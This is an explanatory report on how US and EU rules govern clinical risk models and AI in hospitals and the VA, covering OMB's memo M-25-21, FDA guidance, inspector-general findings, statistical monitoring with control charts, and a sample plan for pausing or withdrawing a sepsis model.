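On April 3, 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the White House, issued *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memorandum known as M-25-21. Much of the memorandum urges agencies to adopt AI faster and with less bureaucracy, but it also sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. A use can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so an agency cannot exempt a model just by having a clinician review its flags.

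Under the memo, no system is too simple to count as AI, so even an ordinary regression like the original REACH VET model qualifies. But the memo excludes software that only follows rules written by people. It would therefore not cover a kidney alert that applies a fixed rule to a blood test, although the Yale trial of such an alert found more deaths at two hospitals.

Section 4(b) of the memo lists seven minimum practices. The examples in the last column are illustrations and do not come from OMB.

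| Practice | What an agency must do | Example for a suicide-risk list |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Test the AI against expected real-world outcomes and plan how to reduce risks | Count how many past suicides the list would have included |
| Impact assessment | Document the purpose, expected benefit, data, costs and effects on rights | State how many attempts the program should prevent |
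| Ongoing monitoring | Look for harm and for changes in the AI, its data or its use | Compare each month's list with later attempts and deaths |
| Training | Teach operators to interpret the output and manage its risks | Explain that about 95% of listed veterans will not attempt suicide within a month |
| Human oversight | Assign accountability and, where practicable, build in a fail-safe | Let clinicians add veterans the model left out |
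| Remedies | Offer timely human review and an appeal, when appropriate | Let a veteran dispute an error in his record |
| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, where appropriate | Ask listed veterans whether the call helped |

Agencies had 365 days, until April 3, 2026, to document these practices. An agency must safely stop any high-impact use that does not comply. A pilot is exempt if it is small and short, the agency's chief AI officer certifies it, people can opt out when possible, and staff still follow the practices where practicable. The chief AI officer can also waive a practice for a particular system after finding in writing that following it would increase risk overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must recertify each waiver every year, report it to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary.

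These duties are substantial, but an agency can meet them without learning whether patients benefit. In its impact assessment, the agency can support the expected benefit with "specific metrics or qualitative analysis", so a written argument is enough. The assessment's independent reviewer works for the same agency and only needs to have had no part in developing the model. The memo also applies to the AI functionality rather than the whole system around it. For REACH VET, that would cover the monthly list but not necessarily the phone calls and treatment that follow, which determine whether the list helps patients. Agencies must have a plan to stop using AI that is not performing "at an appropriate level", but the memo does not define that level.

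### What counts as a principal basis

OMB presumes AI used for patient risk assessment is high-impact if it is a principal basis for an agency's decision. An official who disagrees must explain why in writing to the chief AI officer. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, agencies had decided that 110 uses OMB presumed to be high-impact were not. Many said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution called the test "extremely narrow", and Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, said it would be easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision at all.

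The VA's risk lists show why the wording matters. In REACH VET, the score alone determines whose records clinicians must review, and clinicians then decide what to offer those veterans. The program doesn't require clinicians to decide anything about a veteran just below the threshold. The score is plainly the principal basis for choosing whose record to review, and that choice affects the safety of everyone the model ranks. A VA spokesman told Nextgov/FCW, in a statement about generative AI, that staff always make the decisions about patient care. The VA could apply that reasoning to REACH VET and argue that the model only informs clinicians, but this would describe only the decision about what to offer listed veterans.

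Agencies have applied the label very unevenly. The Department of Health and Human Services called only two of its nearly 450 uses high-impact, and FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'* reported that the department had downgraded several systems it previously considered consequential. Some reclassifications are reasonable. The Department of Energy removed the label from two general-purpose Microsoft assistants at a national laboratory, and those assistants are unlikely to decide anyone's treatment. But agencies classify their own systems, so an agency can avoid all seven practices by judging in writing that a system is not high-impact.

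### What the VA has disclosed

The VA has been more willing than most agencies to apply the high-impact label. Its 2025 inventory listed 367 AI uses and labeled 215 of them high-impact, nearly half of the 445 high-impact uses in the whole government. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, 138 of the 367 were deployed, 21 were in pilots, 136 were not yet deployed and 72 were retired, although Military Times described all of them as operating. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) counted 174 high-impact uses in development or operation, so the other 41 were presumably retired. The VA's health care arm accounts for 253 of the 367 uses and considers 68% of those 253 high-impact, according to U.S. Medicine.

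FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that the VA said it had met the April deadline. The VA filled in nine compliance fields for each of its 90 deployed high-impact AI uses. It also moved four others back to an earlier stage or retired them, which exempted them from the requirements. Several departments, including Justice and Health and Human Services, had posted no update. FedScoop found only one waiver in use, at the Department of Energy.

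The inventory includes both REACH VET and STORM. According to Nextgov/FCW's *VA's latest AI inventory includes new suicide, EHR-focused use cases*, REACH VET was in ongoing use, and the VA had released version 2.0 the year before. If both models are among the 90, as OMB's presumption about patient risk assessment suggests they should be, the VA has answered questions about testing, monitoring and appeal for each. Agencies' answers can be as short as "Yes – Monitoring Established", which leaves out what staff monitor, how often and what they have found.

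According to MeriTalk, the VA also reported a result for STORM in its inventory, a 22% decrease in mortality associated with use of the tool. That figure matches the adjusted odds ratio of 0.78 in the VA's randomized rollout, but every center in the trial already had the tool, and the trial tested a wider review requirement. Reporting only the 22% also omits that the trial's main outcome, serious adverse events, did not improve.

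Friedler told FedScoop that the VA's 2025 inventory had less detail than the 2024 version, which explained how the agency managed risks and protected veterans. The VA may be taking the same precautions without describing them, but GAO officials told Military Times that oversight depends on records that an outsider can follow: "Show me, don't just tell me." The VA's spokeswoman said the agency continuously monitors deployed high-impact uses and discontinues any that it cannot bring into compliance. The public cannot check the claim about monitoring for REACH VET without knowing how many suicides and attempts the new version has missed.

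The government-wide figures look much worse, but they are better evidence of what agencies publish than of what safeguards they have in place. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a third-party tally of OMB's published file, found that only 40 of the 445 high-impact uses reported established monitoring and only 16 reported an established appeal process. For each safeguard, about seven in ten uses had no answer. However, the inventory tracks the safeguards only for deployed systems, and many of these uses were not deployed. The VA alone had about 125 high-impact uses that were not deployed, in addition to 90 that were. The tally also may not include the answers the VA added in April.

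### The inspector general's findings

The VA's inspector general, the agency's independent internal watchdog, reviewed chat tools that write text, but not risk models, in the agency's health system. In January, VA OIG's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the health system had no formal mechanism to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI. Staff could use two chat tools to work with patient information, and the officials who introduced them had not coordinated with the VA's National Center for Patient Safety.

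The full report, VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), followed in June. It found that 79 of 135 prompts in a staff library were clinical, mostly for writing notes. The VA had classified as high-impact a tool that listens to appointments and drafts notes, but not the chat tools, even though staff were using them for similar work. VA leaders compared the chat tools to search engines, but the inspectors rejected the comparison because a chat tool composes new text that can end up in a patient's record.

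VA staff file about 180,000 reports a year of medical errors and near misses in a system shared with the Defense Department. The system had no category for AI as a cause, so a nurse reporting a problem with a risk model could not have classified it that way. Inspectors searched the system for any mention of AI and found none. Reports about risk models may still exist, because staff might write "REACH VET" or "STORM" without mentioning AI. After the January warning, the patient safety center planned to add an AI category and teach staff to report AI-related events.

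A new category will help only with harms that staff can connect to a model. If a sepsis alert leads a doctor to give an unnecessary drug and the patient reacts badly, someone may report it. But staff have no alert to report when a veteran who was never on REACH VET's list dies by suicide, and such veterans accounted for more than 98% of the suicides in the 2018 data.

The inspectors recommended that the VA define acceptable clinical uses of the chat tools, consider giving those tools the safeguards that high-impact tools have, and address AI risks in its existing safety programs. The VA agreed with the second and third recommendations, agreed in principle with the first, and set a target of April 2027 for all three. None of the recommendations requires the VA to do anything new about the accuracy or results of its risk models.

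### When a private hospital's alert is a medical device

OMB's memo does not apply to private hospitals. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may regulate their models, since it oversees medical devices, including some software. The law exempts certain software that supports clinicians' decisions. Among other conditions, the software must offer information or options rather than a specific directive, and clinicians must be able to review the basis for its recommendations.

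FDA revised its guidance on this exemption on January 6, 2026. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The law firm Covington concluded in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the changes were not a fundamental shift toward deregulation. Gonzalez and Newberger, in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026), found it unusual that FDA made changes this large without first asking for public comment.

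FDA oversight of risk models depends heavily on how soon the predicted event would happen. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), from the law firm Cooley, reports that FDA's guidance gives examples of risk scores for which the agency intends not to enforce device rules, such as software that estimates a patient's cardiovascular risk from test results and lifestyle. But Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* quotes another example, software that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours, which remains a device that FDA will oversee.

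FDA's guidance is not entirely consistent about time-critical software. FDA removed most of the earlier wording that automatically excluded such software from the exemption. The National Law Review noted that some of it remains, perhaps by oversight, although FDA also added new language on the subject. CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, lists sepsis alerts among the software that FDA still treats as a device. That is the safer reading for a hospital, since a sepsis alert predicts an emergency within hours. A private health system with a monthly suicide-risk list or a one-year overdose score would have a better case for the exemption, although the harm from a missed patient is just as serious.

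When a model is regulated as a device, its manufacturer has most of the duties. The manufacturer must report deaths and serious injuries that the device may have caused or contributed to, and hospitals must also report such deaths. These reports concern what happens to patients, but they have the same weakness as the VA's error reports. When a sepsis patient dies without an alert, staff may attribute the death to the infection and never check the model's score.

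Models that hospitals build for themselves do not fit easily into this system. Kaiser's deterioration program and Duke's Sepsis Watch both came from within a health system rather than from a vendor. According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb argues that Congress should create a separate framework for models that academic medical centers develop and use, rather than regulating them as commercial devices or leaving them unregulated.

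*FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency plans to finalize its guidance on AI-enabled devices over the coming year and to draft advice on generative AI. In August 2026, FDA issued a discussion paper with questions about how to monitor generative devices after they go on sale, a category that excludes conventional sepsis models.

### Transparency, discrimination and accreditation

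The federal rule closest to the problem of Epic's confidential performance reports is HTI-1, a 2024 rule for developers of certified record software. Since January 2025, it has required them to give customers a standard set of facts about each predictive model they supply, including the data behind the model, how the developer tested it on outside patients, how accurate and fair it was, and how often the developer updates it. The rule sets no minimum accuracy and does not require hospitals to read the information or run their own tests. A developer could satisfy it by disclosing an AUC measured with the same flattering definition of sepsis that Epic first used.

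Even so, disclosure would have helped a hospital that wanted to ask the right questions in 2018. In December 2025 the health department proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would remove these requirements as part of a broader cut in software regulation. Without them, a hospital would have to get the same facts through its contract, which is easier for a large system than for a small rural hospital with only one available vendor.

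The anti-discrimination rule applies to hospitals themselves. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programs that receive federal money, and a 2024 regulation explicitly extended the ban to tools that support patient care decisions. The regulation gave hospitals until May 2025 to start making reasonable efforts to find tools that use race, sex, age, disability or similar characteristics as inputs, and to reduce any resulting risk of discrimination.

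Searching for inputs such as race will identify only some of the models that may discriminate. The original REACH VET model used race, so a private hospital with a similar model would have to examine it. STORM does not use race, yet Black patients had fewer recorded overdoses and suicide-related events than White patients with similar scores. The general ban would still apply to a tool like STORM, but a hospital would have to compare outcomes by group to discover the difference, and the regulation does not specifically require that comparison.

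The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, including the VA's, issued guidance on AI in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry and academic group. VA OIG lists seven elements of the guidance: governance, privacy and transparency, data security, ongoing quality monitoring, voluntary and blinded reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and staff training. The guidance covers risk models as well as generative tools, and it recommends that hospitals keep checking a model after they start using it. But it is not an accreditation standard, so a hospital does not lose its accreditation for ignoring it.

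### The European Union

The EU's AI Act puts duties on both developers and the organizations that use their systems. It classifies AI as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs outside assessment before sale. This category includes most software that guides diagnosis or treatment. The Act also lists systems that triage emergency patients as high-risk.

Developers of high-risk systems must collect and analyze performance data for as long as a system is in use. They must also design the system so that its overseers can understand its limits, override it and stop it. The Act mentions automation bias by name. A hospital must assign trained staff to oversee the system, follow its instructions for use and monitor how it works. If the hospital has reason to think the system poses a risk to health, it must suspend use and inform the developer.

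The duty to suspend is more direct than anything in the American rules for private hospitals, but it depends on someone noticing the risk. The Act originally set these duties to begin in August 2026 for emergency triage systems and August 2027 for medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028, respectively, at the latest.

### How many hospitals test their models

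With so few binding duties, local practice varies. In *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, Nong and colleagues (2025) analyzed a 2023 national survey and found that about 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those hospitals, 61% had tested the models for accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% had tested them for bias.

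Roughly four in ten hospitals with predictive models did not report a local accuracy test, two years after the Michigan study showed how much a vendor's figures could differ from local results. Hospitals that built their own models, belonged to a larger system or had more money were more likely to test, so those that relied most on vendors' figures were often the least able to check them.

The 61% may also overstate how closely hospitals monitor their models. The hospitals reported it themselves, and a single test before launch could count the same as monthly checks.

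### Paperwork and patients

The rules differ most in how close they come to patients' outcomes.

| Rule | Who must act | Closest it comes to patients' outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| OMB memorandum | Federal agencies | Tests must reflect expected outcomes, but counts of deaths or attempts are optional |
| FDA device rules | Manufacturers, and hospitals for some reports | Reports of deaths and injuries that someone links to the device |
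| HTI-1 transparency rule | Developers of record software | Disclosure of accuracy figures |
| Section 1557 regulation | Hospitals with federal funding | Reasonable efforts to reduce discrimination |
| Joint Commission and CHAI guidance | Hospitals, voluntarily | Quality monitoring and reports of safety events |
| EU AI Act | Developers and hospitals | Lifelong performance data and suspension if a risk appears |

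None of these monitoring duties requires a hospital or agency to compare patients who had the program with similar patients who did not. An overseer could therefore collect every required document and still miss the most important findings about these systems, which came from such comparisons. The higher death rate at two hospitals in the Yale trial was visible only because the trial withheld alerts for other patients. The VA could tell that REACH VET had no detectable effect on deaths only by comparing listed veterans with others.

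Appeals are an especially poor fit for risk models. The idea in OMB's memo comes from decisions such as denying a benefit, where people know that an agency has turned them down. A veteran whom REACH VET ranks too low is not told. A patient whose doctor stops an opioid prescription after a STORM review does know that something has changed, so an appeal could help if the doctor explains the score's role.

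### The case for lighter rules

Some of these duties may take more work than they are worth. The VA's 90 deployed high-impact uses required 810 entries in its inventory, and the people who write such entries are often people who could be checking the models instead. VA OIG reported in January that the National AI Institute, which helps coordinate AI in the VA's health system, had three staff. GAO found that the VA struggled to comply with federal AI policies and to secure enough technical resources and money.

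Delay can also harm patients. Kaiser's deterioration program was associated with a 16% lower risk of death among flagged patients, so delaying a similarly effective program for a year of paperwork would probably lead to more deaths. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) similarly warns that a badly designed framework for generative devices could delay access to useful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber represents companies that sell such devices, but the concern is legitimate, and the Chamber concedes that rules can be too lax as well as too strict.

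The evidence on drift is also a reason not to require strict approval of every change. The second version of Epic's sepsis model depends on retraining at each hospital, and the VA's kidney and surgery models needed repeated recalibration. If each update required a new federal review, hospitals might keep using outdated models or go back to simple checklists like SIRS, which face less scrutiny and can perform worse.

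Another proposal would move responsibility from hospitals to developers. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that provider groups want the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative devices, because the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. This is only partly true for risk models. A developer knows the formula and can test it across many customers, but the accuracy of Epic's first sepsis model varied widely even within one hospital network, and only the hospitals had the patients, staff and records that would explain the variation.

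These arguments apply more to lengthy forms and slow approvals than to measuring results. Checking 50 overridden alerts takes a reviewer about 12 hours, and the VA's researchers have already shown how to count the suicides and attempts that REACH VET misses. OMB could drop several of its required fields and ask for those counts each year instead, which would be less work for the VA and give veterans more information.

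## Deciding when to review, pause or withdraw a model

Most monitoring rules leave the hospital or agency to decide which findings call for action. Those findings differ between programs because a fault that shows up within a week in one can stay hidden for years in another.

| Program | Event | How common | Threshold | Who responds | Strongest evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
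| Epic sepsis model, first version | Sepsis, within hours | 7% of stays in Michigan | Score of 5 to 8 | Nurse, doctor or response team | Randomized study at MetroHealth: antibiotics almost an hour sooner | Missed two in three cases in Michigan |
| Kaiser deterioration alert | Death on the ward or unplanned intensive care, within 12 hours | 8% of stays flagged | 8% risk | Remote nurse, then rapid-response nurse | Staggered start at 19 hospitals: 16% lower risk of death | Nobody knows how it helped |
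| Yale kidney alert | Worsening injury, dialysis or death, within 14 days | 21% of patients in the trial | Fixed rule on a blood test | Any clinician opening the chart | Randomized trial: no overall benefit | Unexplained extra deaths at two hospitals |
| VA kidney models | Kidney injury during a stay | 6% to 8% of admissions | None (old records) | Nobody | Nine years of follow-up | Predicted too many injuries |
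| REACH VET | Suicide, within a month | 3 in 100,000 patients a month | Top 0.1% at each facility | Coordinator, then clinician | Comparison with earlier years: fewer recorded attempts | Missed 98% of suicides |
| STORM | Overdose or suicide-related event, within a year | Under 2% of trial controls in four months | 6.09% risk | Review team | Random start dates at 140 centers: 22% lower odds of death | Recorded harms did not fall |

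The programs differ most in how often the event occurs and how soon anyone learns of it. During the 2021 sepsis study, one Michigan health system had about 240 sepsis cases a month, more than the 179 suicides a month among all VA patients in 2018. A hospital can usually tell within days or weeks whether a flagged patient had sepsis, while national suicide figures take years to appear. A sepsis team can therefore correct its model using recent outcomes, but a suicide-prevention team has to rely mostly on attempts, the model's inputs and counts of what staff did.

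### What a control chart can detect

Any measure moves up and down by chance, so an overseer needs to know how much movement is normal. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, recommend control charts, which hospitals already use in other quality work. A control chart plots a measure over time between two limits. Movement inside the limits is probably ordinary variation. A point outside them suggests that something has changed, such as a treatment guideline, and someone should investigate the cause.

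The limits usually lie three standard errors on either side of the normal value. For a percentage p measured on n patients, they are

p ± 3 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

If a hospital flags 660 patients a month, about as many as Michigan did, with a PPV of 12%, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points and the limits are near 8% and 16%. If nothing changes, the PPV will fall outside those limits by chance about once in 30 years. The same method gives very different results for the VA's suicide list.

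| Measure | Normal value | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Share of stays flagged, one hospital, weekly (850 stays) | 18% | 14% to 22% |
| PPV, one hospital, monthly (660 flagged patients) | 12% | 8% to 16% |
| Share of all attempts and suicides that were on the VA list, national, monthly (2,236 events) | 14.5% | 12.3% to 16.8% |
| Suicides on the VA list, national, yearly | 41 | 22 to 60 |
| Suicides on the VA list, one medical center, yearly | 0.3 | 0 to 1 |

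Nationally, about 3.4 listed veterans die by suicide each month. A month with no deaths would be within a monthly chart's control limits, so the chart could not show an improvement even if the program prevented every suicide. On a yearly chart, the number of deaths would have to fall by almost half to show an improvement.

A single medical center has about one such death every three and a half years. Two in one year would cross the limit, but if all 140 centers were the same size and equally good, about five would still cross it in any given year. Investigators would then look for failures at centers that had only been unlucky. A center whose staff never called anyone could easily go three years without a death on its list.

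Staff can still learn something from a single death that the counts don't show. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) proposes reviewing AI failures the way surgeons review deaths, by reconstructing the case without assigning blame. For a veteran who died by suicide, reviewers would need his scores, the data behind them, the model version and a record of what staff did. They could then see whether the model ranked him low because a private hospital's records were missing, or whether it listed him as high-risk but staff called him too late.

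Ordinary control charts are slow to detect small, lasting changes. If the hospital's true PPV fell from 12% to 10%, the monthly figure would take about 16 months, on average, to cross the lower limit. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart is faster because it adds up the shortfalls. Each month the hospital calculates

new total = old total + (12 − this month's PPV in percent) − 1,

and resets the total to zero if it is negative. With an alarm set at 4, the chart would detect the fall to 10% in about five months, and it would give no more false alarms than the ordinary chart's lower limit. For a fall to 8%, both charts take about two months.

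*Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* warns that users may question the value of pausing a model over a drop in performance that is statistically significant but clinically unimportant. For example, if PPV falls from 12% to 10%, staff check ten patients for each case of sepsis instead of about eight, which most hospitals could tolerate. Guan and colleagues define degradation as a fall below the validation result by more than a margin set in advance. Clinicians should choose that margin, since they know what other work the extra checks would displace.

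### The cost of watching everything

Each added measure increases the number of false alarms. With three-standard-error limits, a stable measure gives a false alarm in about 0.27% of checks. A hospital that checks 20 unrelated measures every month makes 240 checks a year and has a 48% chance of at least one false alarm in that time. If it narrows the limits to two standard errors to catch problems sooner, it should expect about 11 false alarms a year. Staff who investigate one false alarm a month will probably develop alert fatigue and start to skim the alarms.

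Dividing patients into groups multiplies the number of checks. Five measures for six groups require 30 charts, and the smallest groups have the widest limits. One remedy is to track fewer measures. For its first monitoring plan, which covered software that drafts visit notes, the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) asked a panel to rate each possible measure from 1 to 9. A measure advanced only if it scored at least 7 for importance and 5 for feasibility, according to UCSF's *IMPACC Monitoring*. Another remedy is to fix the total false alarm rate in advance. This is consistent with *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025), which argues for replacing sporadic manual checks with statistically valid tests.

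### What hospitals have caught

The most detailed public account comes from the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota, where a model called Control Tower predicts which inpatients need palliative care. The data science team had no up-to-date outcomes to compare with the model's predictions, so it monitored the risk scores and the model's 126 inputs. Faust, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice*, describe a gradual fall in recorded troponin tests, which detect heart damage. Doctors were still ordering the tests, but the laboratory had adopted a new code that the model did not recognize. The team fixed the problem by linking the new code to the old input. In November 2022, a change to a database of diagnosis codes broke one of the model's queries, which also had to be repaired.

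Mayo's team took six months to build its monitoring platform, and four people took turns checking it every Monday and Thursday. A check took 5 to 10 minutes if nothing was wrong, so routine checks took only 9 to 17 hours a year, not counting repairs. Mayo also decided in advance what to tell clinicians. A yellow notice means that scores may be out of date and that staff should use their discretion. A red notice means that the tool has a serious fault, such as a missing input, and that staff should not use it until the team has fixed it.

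Clalit Health Services in Israel uses a model to rank chronically ill patients for nursing follow-up. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) reports that in mid-2023 Clalit's monitoring detected a shift in one of the model's 48 inputs, the latest result of a common blood test. The model predicts hospitalization over the following year, so a check based on outcomes could have taken many months longer.

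These teams found faults because someone was assigned to look for them. In interviews for *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, a computer scientist recalled a laboratory system that produced wrong results for six months before a researcher happened to notice. To avoid this, Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026) recommend in *AI Safety in Health Systems* naming the people responsible for each model and having a separate team oversee them. At Duke Health, every AI tool has a clinical owner and a model owner. Staff can also mark a safety report as involving AI, which brings a specialist reviewer into the investigation.

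Hospitals have published much less about models they switched off. By 2022, UW Health in Wisconsin had overseen ten deployments and two retirements, and had rejected one model before use (Liao, Adelaine and colleagues, 2022, *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment*). One of the retired models predicted crowded days in an emergency department so that managers could call in an extra doctor. It became unnecessary when the hospital increased its regular staffing. UW Health counts removal for errors or poor performance separately from retirement, and reported no such removals. Its models may all have worked well, but hospitals also have little reason to publicize a failure. Michigan's pause of its sepsis alerts in 2020 is still one of the few well-documented examples of a hospital stopping a model's alerts.

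Many hospitals do not monitor AI after implementing it. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* reports that 58.1% of hospitals in a national US sample monitored AI after implementation in 2024, most of them without continuous checks for drift. Cost is part of the reason. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) says most health systems lack the staff or funding to monitor comprehensively, and that measuring effects on deaths or readmissions takes considerable time and expertise.

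### A plan for one hospital

Stanford Health Care writes a monitoring plan for each system. Keyes, Callahan and colleagues (2025) say in *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* that each plan should specify what to measure, when to review it, who must act and what they should do. The plan below does this for a sepsis model at an invented hospital with 3,700 stays a month. Each month, the model flags 660 patients, of whom 79 have sepsis, and misses another 50 cases.

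| When | Measure | Trigger | Action | Who may order it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two months before launch | Silent trial: cases flagged before any treatment order | Below 40% | Do not switch on | Governance committee |
| Every hour | Required inputs | A key input is missing | Hide the scores and tell staff | Software, or IT staff on call |
| Weekly | Share of stays flagged | Outside 14% to 22% | Check inputs that day, and pause if staff cannot keep up | Model owner (check), senior nurse on duty (pause) |
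| Weekly | Alerts answered within three hours, normally 73% | Below 62% | Ask staff why, then change the display or staffing | Clinical owner |
| Monthly | PPV | Outside 8% to 16%, or a CUSUM alarm | Find the cause within two weeks | Model owner |
| Monthly | Charts of 50 patients whose alerts staff overrode | Four or more had sepsis | Review training and alert design | Clinical owner |
| Quarterly | Observed cases divided by predicted cases | Outside 0.85 to 1.15 | Find the cause, then repair or recalibrate | Governance committee |
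| Quarterly | Sensitivity in each patient group over the past year | 12 points below average | Review missed cases, then repair or restrict | Governance committee |
| First 16 months of use | Deaths with alerts shown and hidden | Clear harm, or no useful benefit | Stop the study or withdraw the model | Independent committee (stop), governance committee (withdraw) |

The 40% trigger is a judgement about what makes an alert worth having, and another hospital might reasonably choose 30% or 50%. Most of the other limits depend on the hospital's size. A hospital a quarter as large would need limits twice as wide, or would have to wait four times as long for the same precision.

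The silent trial also provides the normal values for the charts. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes how the Montreal Heart Institute did this with a heart-imaging model, running it silently before doctors saw its results. A silent trial can't measure response times, so the hospital would set that limit after the first weeks of use.

The hospital should calculate the PPV by applying an automatic definition of sepsis to all 660 flagged patients. A sample of 50 charts would give limits of 0% and 26%, so only a large rise in the PPV would fall outside them. Fifty charts are enough for judging overrides, as with the two invented hospitals that both overrode 80% of alerts. The trigger here is four cases instead of five because a smaller share of the alerts are correct. The reviews take about 150 hours a year, far more than Mayo spent on its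 twice-weekly checks.

Overrides can also help a hospital decide which alerts to examine first. *Giving Your Electronic Health Record a Checkup After COVID-19* describes a system at NYU Langone Health in New York that prompts the people responsible for each alert to review how often it appears. The reviews began with alerts that appeared often and were often overridden. This order makes sense for a large backlog, but the same criteria would be a poor basis for deleting alerts, because staff may be overriding alerts that are correct.

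The model's performance in a subgroup takes longer to judge because there are fewer cases. A group that makes up a tenth of the hospital's patients has about 39 sepsis cases a quarter, so its measured sensitivity could fall by 23 points through chance alone. With a full year of cases, the figure is about 12 points. If the model does worse for one group, the hospital could withdraw it for that group alone. *An AI-Assisted Tool to Predict Continuous Glucose Monitor Adherence in Children*, a study protocol from Oman, commits its researchers to pausing the model's output for any group with a meaningful disparity while they recalibrate it. This protects the group from bad predictions but also removes any help the model was giving. Before pausing the sepsis alert for a group, the hospital should check whether those patients would do better with a flawed alert or with none.

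The outcome study is the only part of the plan that shows whether patients benefit, and it takes the most resources. Suppose 10% of flagged patients die without alerts, and the hospital hopes for the 16% relative reduction in deaths seen at Kaiser. If it shows a random half of the flags and hides the rest, it needs about 10,200 flagged patients, or nearly 16 months, for an 80% chance of detecting that effect. Randomizing whole wards would take longer. The hospital could also use the hidden half to measure the model's PPV without the alerts affecting it, but with only 330 of these patients a month, the limits for PPV would widen to about 7% and 17%. The limit for response times must widen too, because staff see half as many alerts.

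The plan lets a nurse or an IT worker pause the model at any hour, but only the committee may withdraw it, or restart it after a pause for anything more than a brief data fault. People who built or championed a model may be too willing to explain away bad results, so they should not have the final say. They should still take part in the discussion, because they are often the only ones who know why an input changed.

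### Should a model switch itself off?

Automatic shutoff can stop a failing model quickly, whereas a committee that meets monthly may leave it running for weeks. It also does not rely on staff, who may hesitate to switch off a tool that senior managers have praised. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* recommends suspending a system whenever required inputs are unavailable or its performance falls outside preset limits.

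The argument against pausing a model is that, if it works, patients lose its benefit. Kaiser's program was associated with about 3 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients admitted. If the invented hospital's alert were as effective, switching it off by mistake for a week would lead to two or three more deaths. If a broken alert did as much harm as a working one does good, a pause would be worthwhile only when the alert was more likely broken than not.

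Whether an alarm meets that standard depends on how many measures can trigger it. Suppose a real fault begins in one month out of 50, and the charts catch half of such faults in the month they begin. If only one measure can switch the model off, about 79% of shutoffs will be due to a real fault. If any of 20 measures can switch it off, and together they catch no more faults than the single measure did, that share falls to 16%.

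Whether software or a person makes the decision should therefore depend on the kind of fault. Software can verify that an input is missing, and a score calculated without it may be meaningless, so the software should immediately hide the score and show that none is available. A drop in PPV could come from a milder flu season, a change in how doctors diagnose sepsis, or care that prevented cases. None of these is a reason to switch off the model, and only a person can tell them apart. To limit delay, the hospital can set a deadline after which the model pauses unless someone with authority has reviewed the alarm and signed a reason for keeping the model on.

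The decision to pause a model also depends on the evidence of its benefit. A hospital that has never shown that its alert helps patients has little to lose from a mistaken pause, as Michigan's experience of switching its alert off in 2020 suggests. A program with good evidence of saving lives deserves more caution before a pause and a better backup. Joyce and colleagues advise hospitals to prepare a substitute workflow before launch, which for sepsis might mean going back to a checklist of vital signs. *AEGIS*, a proposed system for governing medical AI, has a separate category for the worst case, in which the model in use appears unsafe and its intended replacement has failed testing. A hospital without a substitute workflow would then have to either keep using a model that appears unsafe or switch it off with nothing to replace it.

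### When a pause should become permanent

A hospital should withdraw a model if repairs have failed, if a fair comparison rules out a worthwhile benefit, or if the need has passed, as it did in Wisconsin. If a study is inconclusive, the hospital can extend the comparison, but it should decide in advance how long it will wait. Otherwise the model will stay in use indefinitely because nobody has shown that it is useless.

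*Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI* (2021) suggests sunset clauses for systems whose performance nobody can monitor. Under such a clause, a system's license expires after a short period unless it passes testing again. A version of this would suit the VA's suicide list, whose effect on deaths may stay unknown for many years. Withdrawing the program now would be hard to justify, since its calls cost little and recorded attempts fell. But the VA could commit to a date by which it must publish new results or end the program.

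The VA could also keep running the old model in the background alongside version 2.0 and compare the share of suicide attempts and suicides that occurred among patients on each list. A difference of two or three percentage points would be visible within a few months, and if the new version did worse, the VA could go back to the old one the following month.
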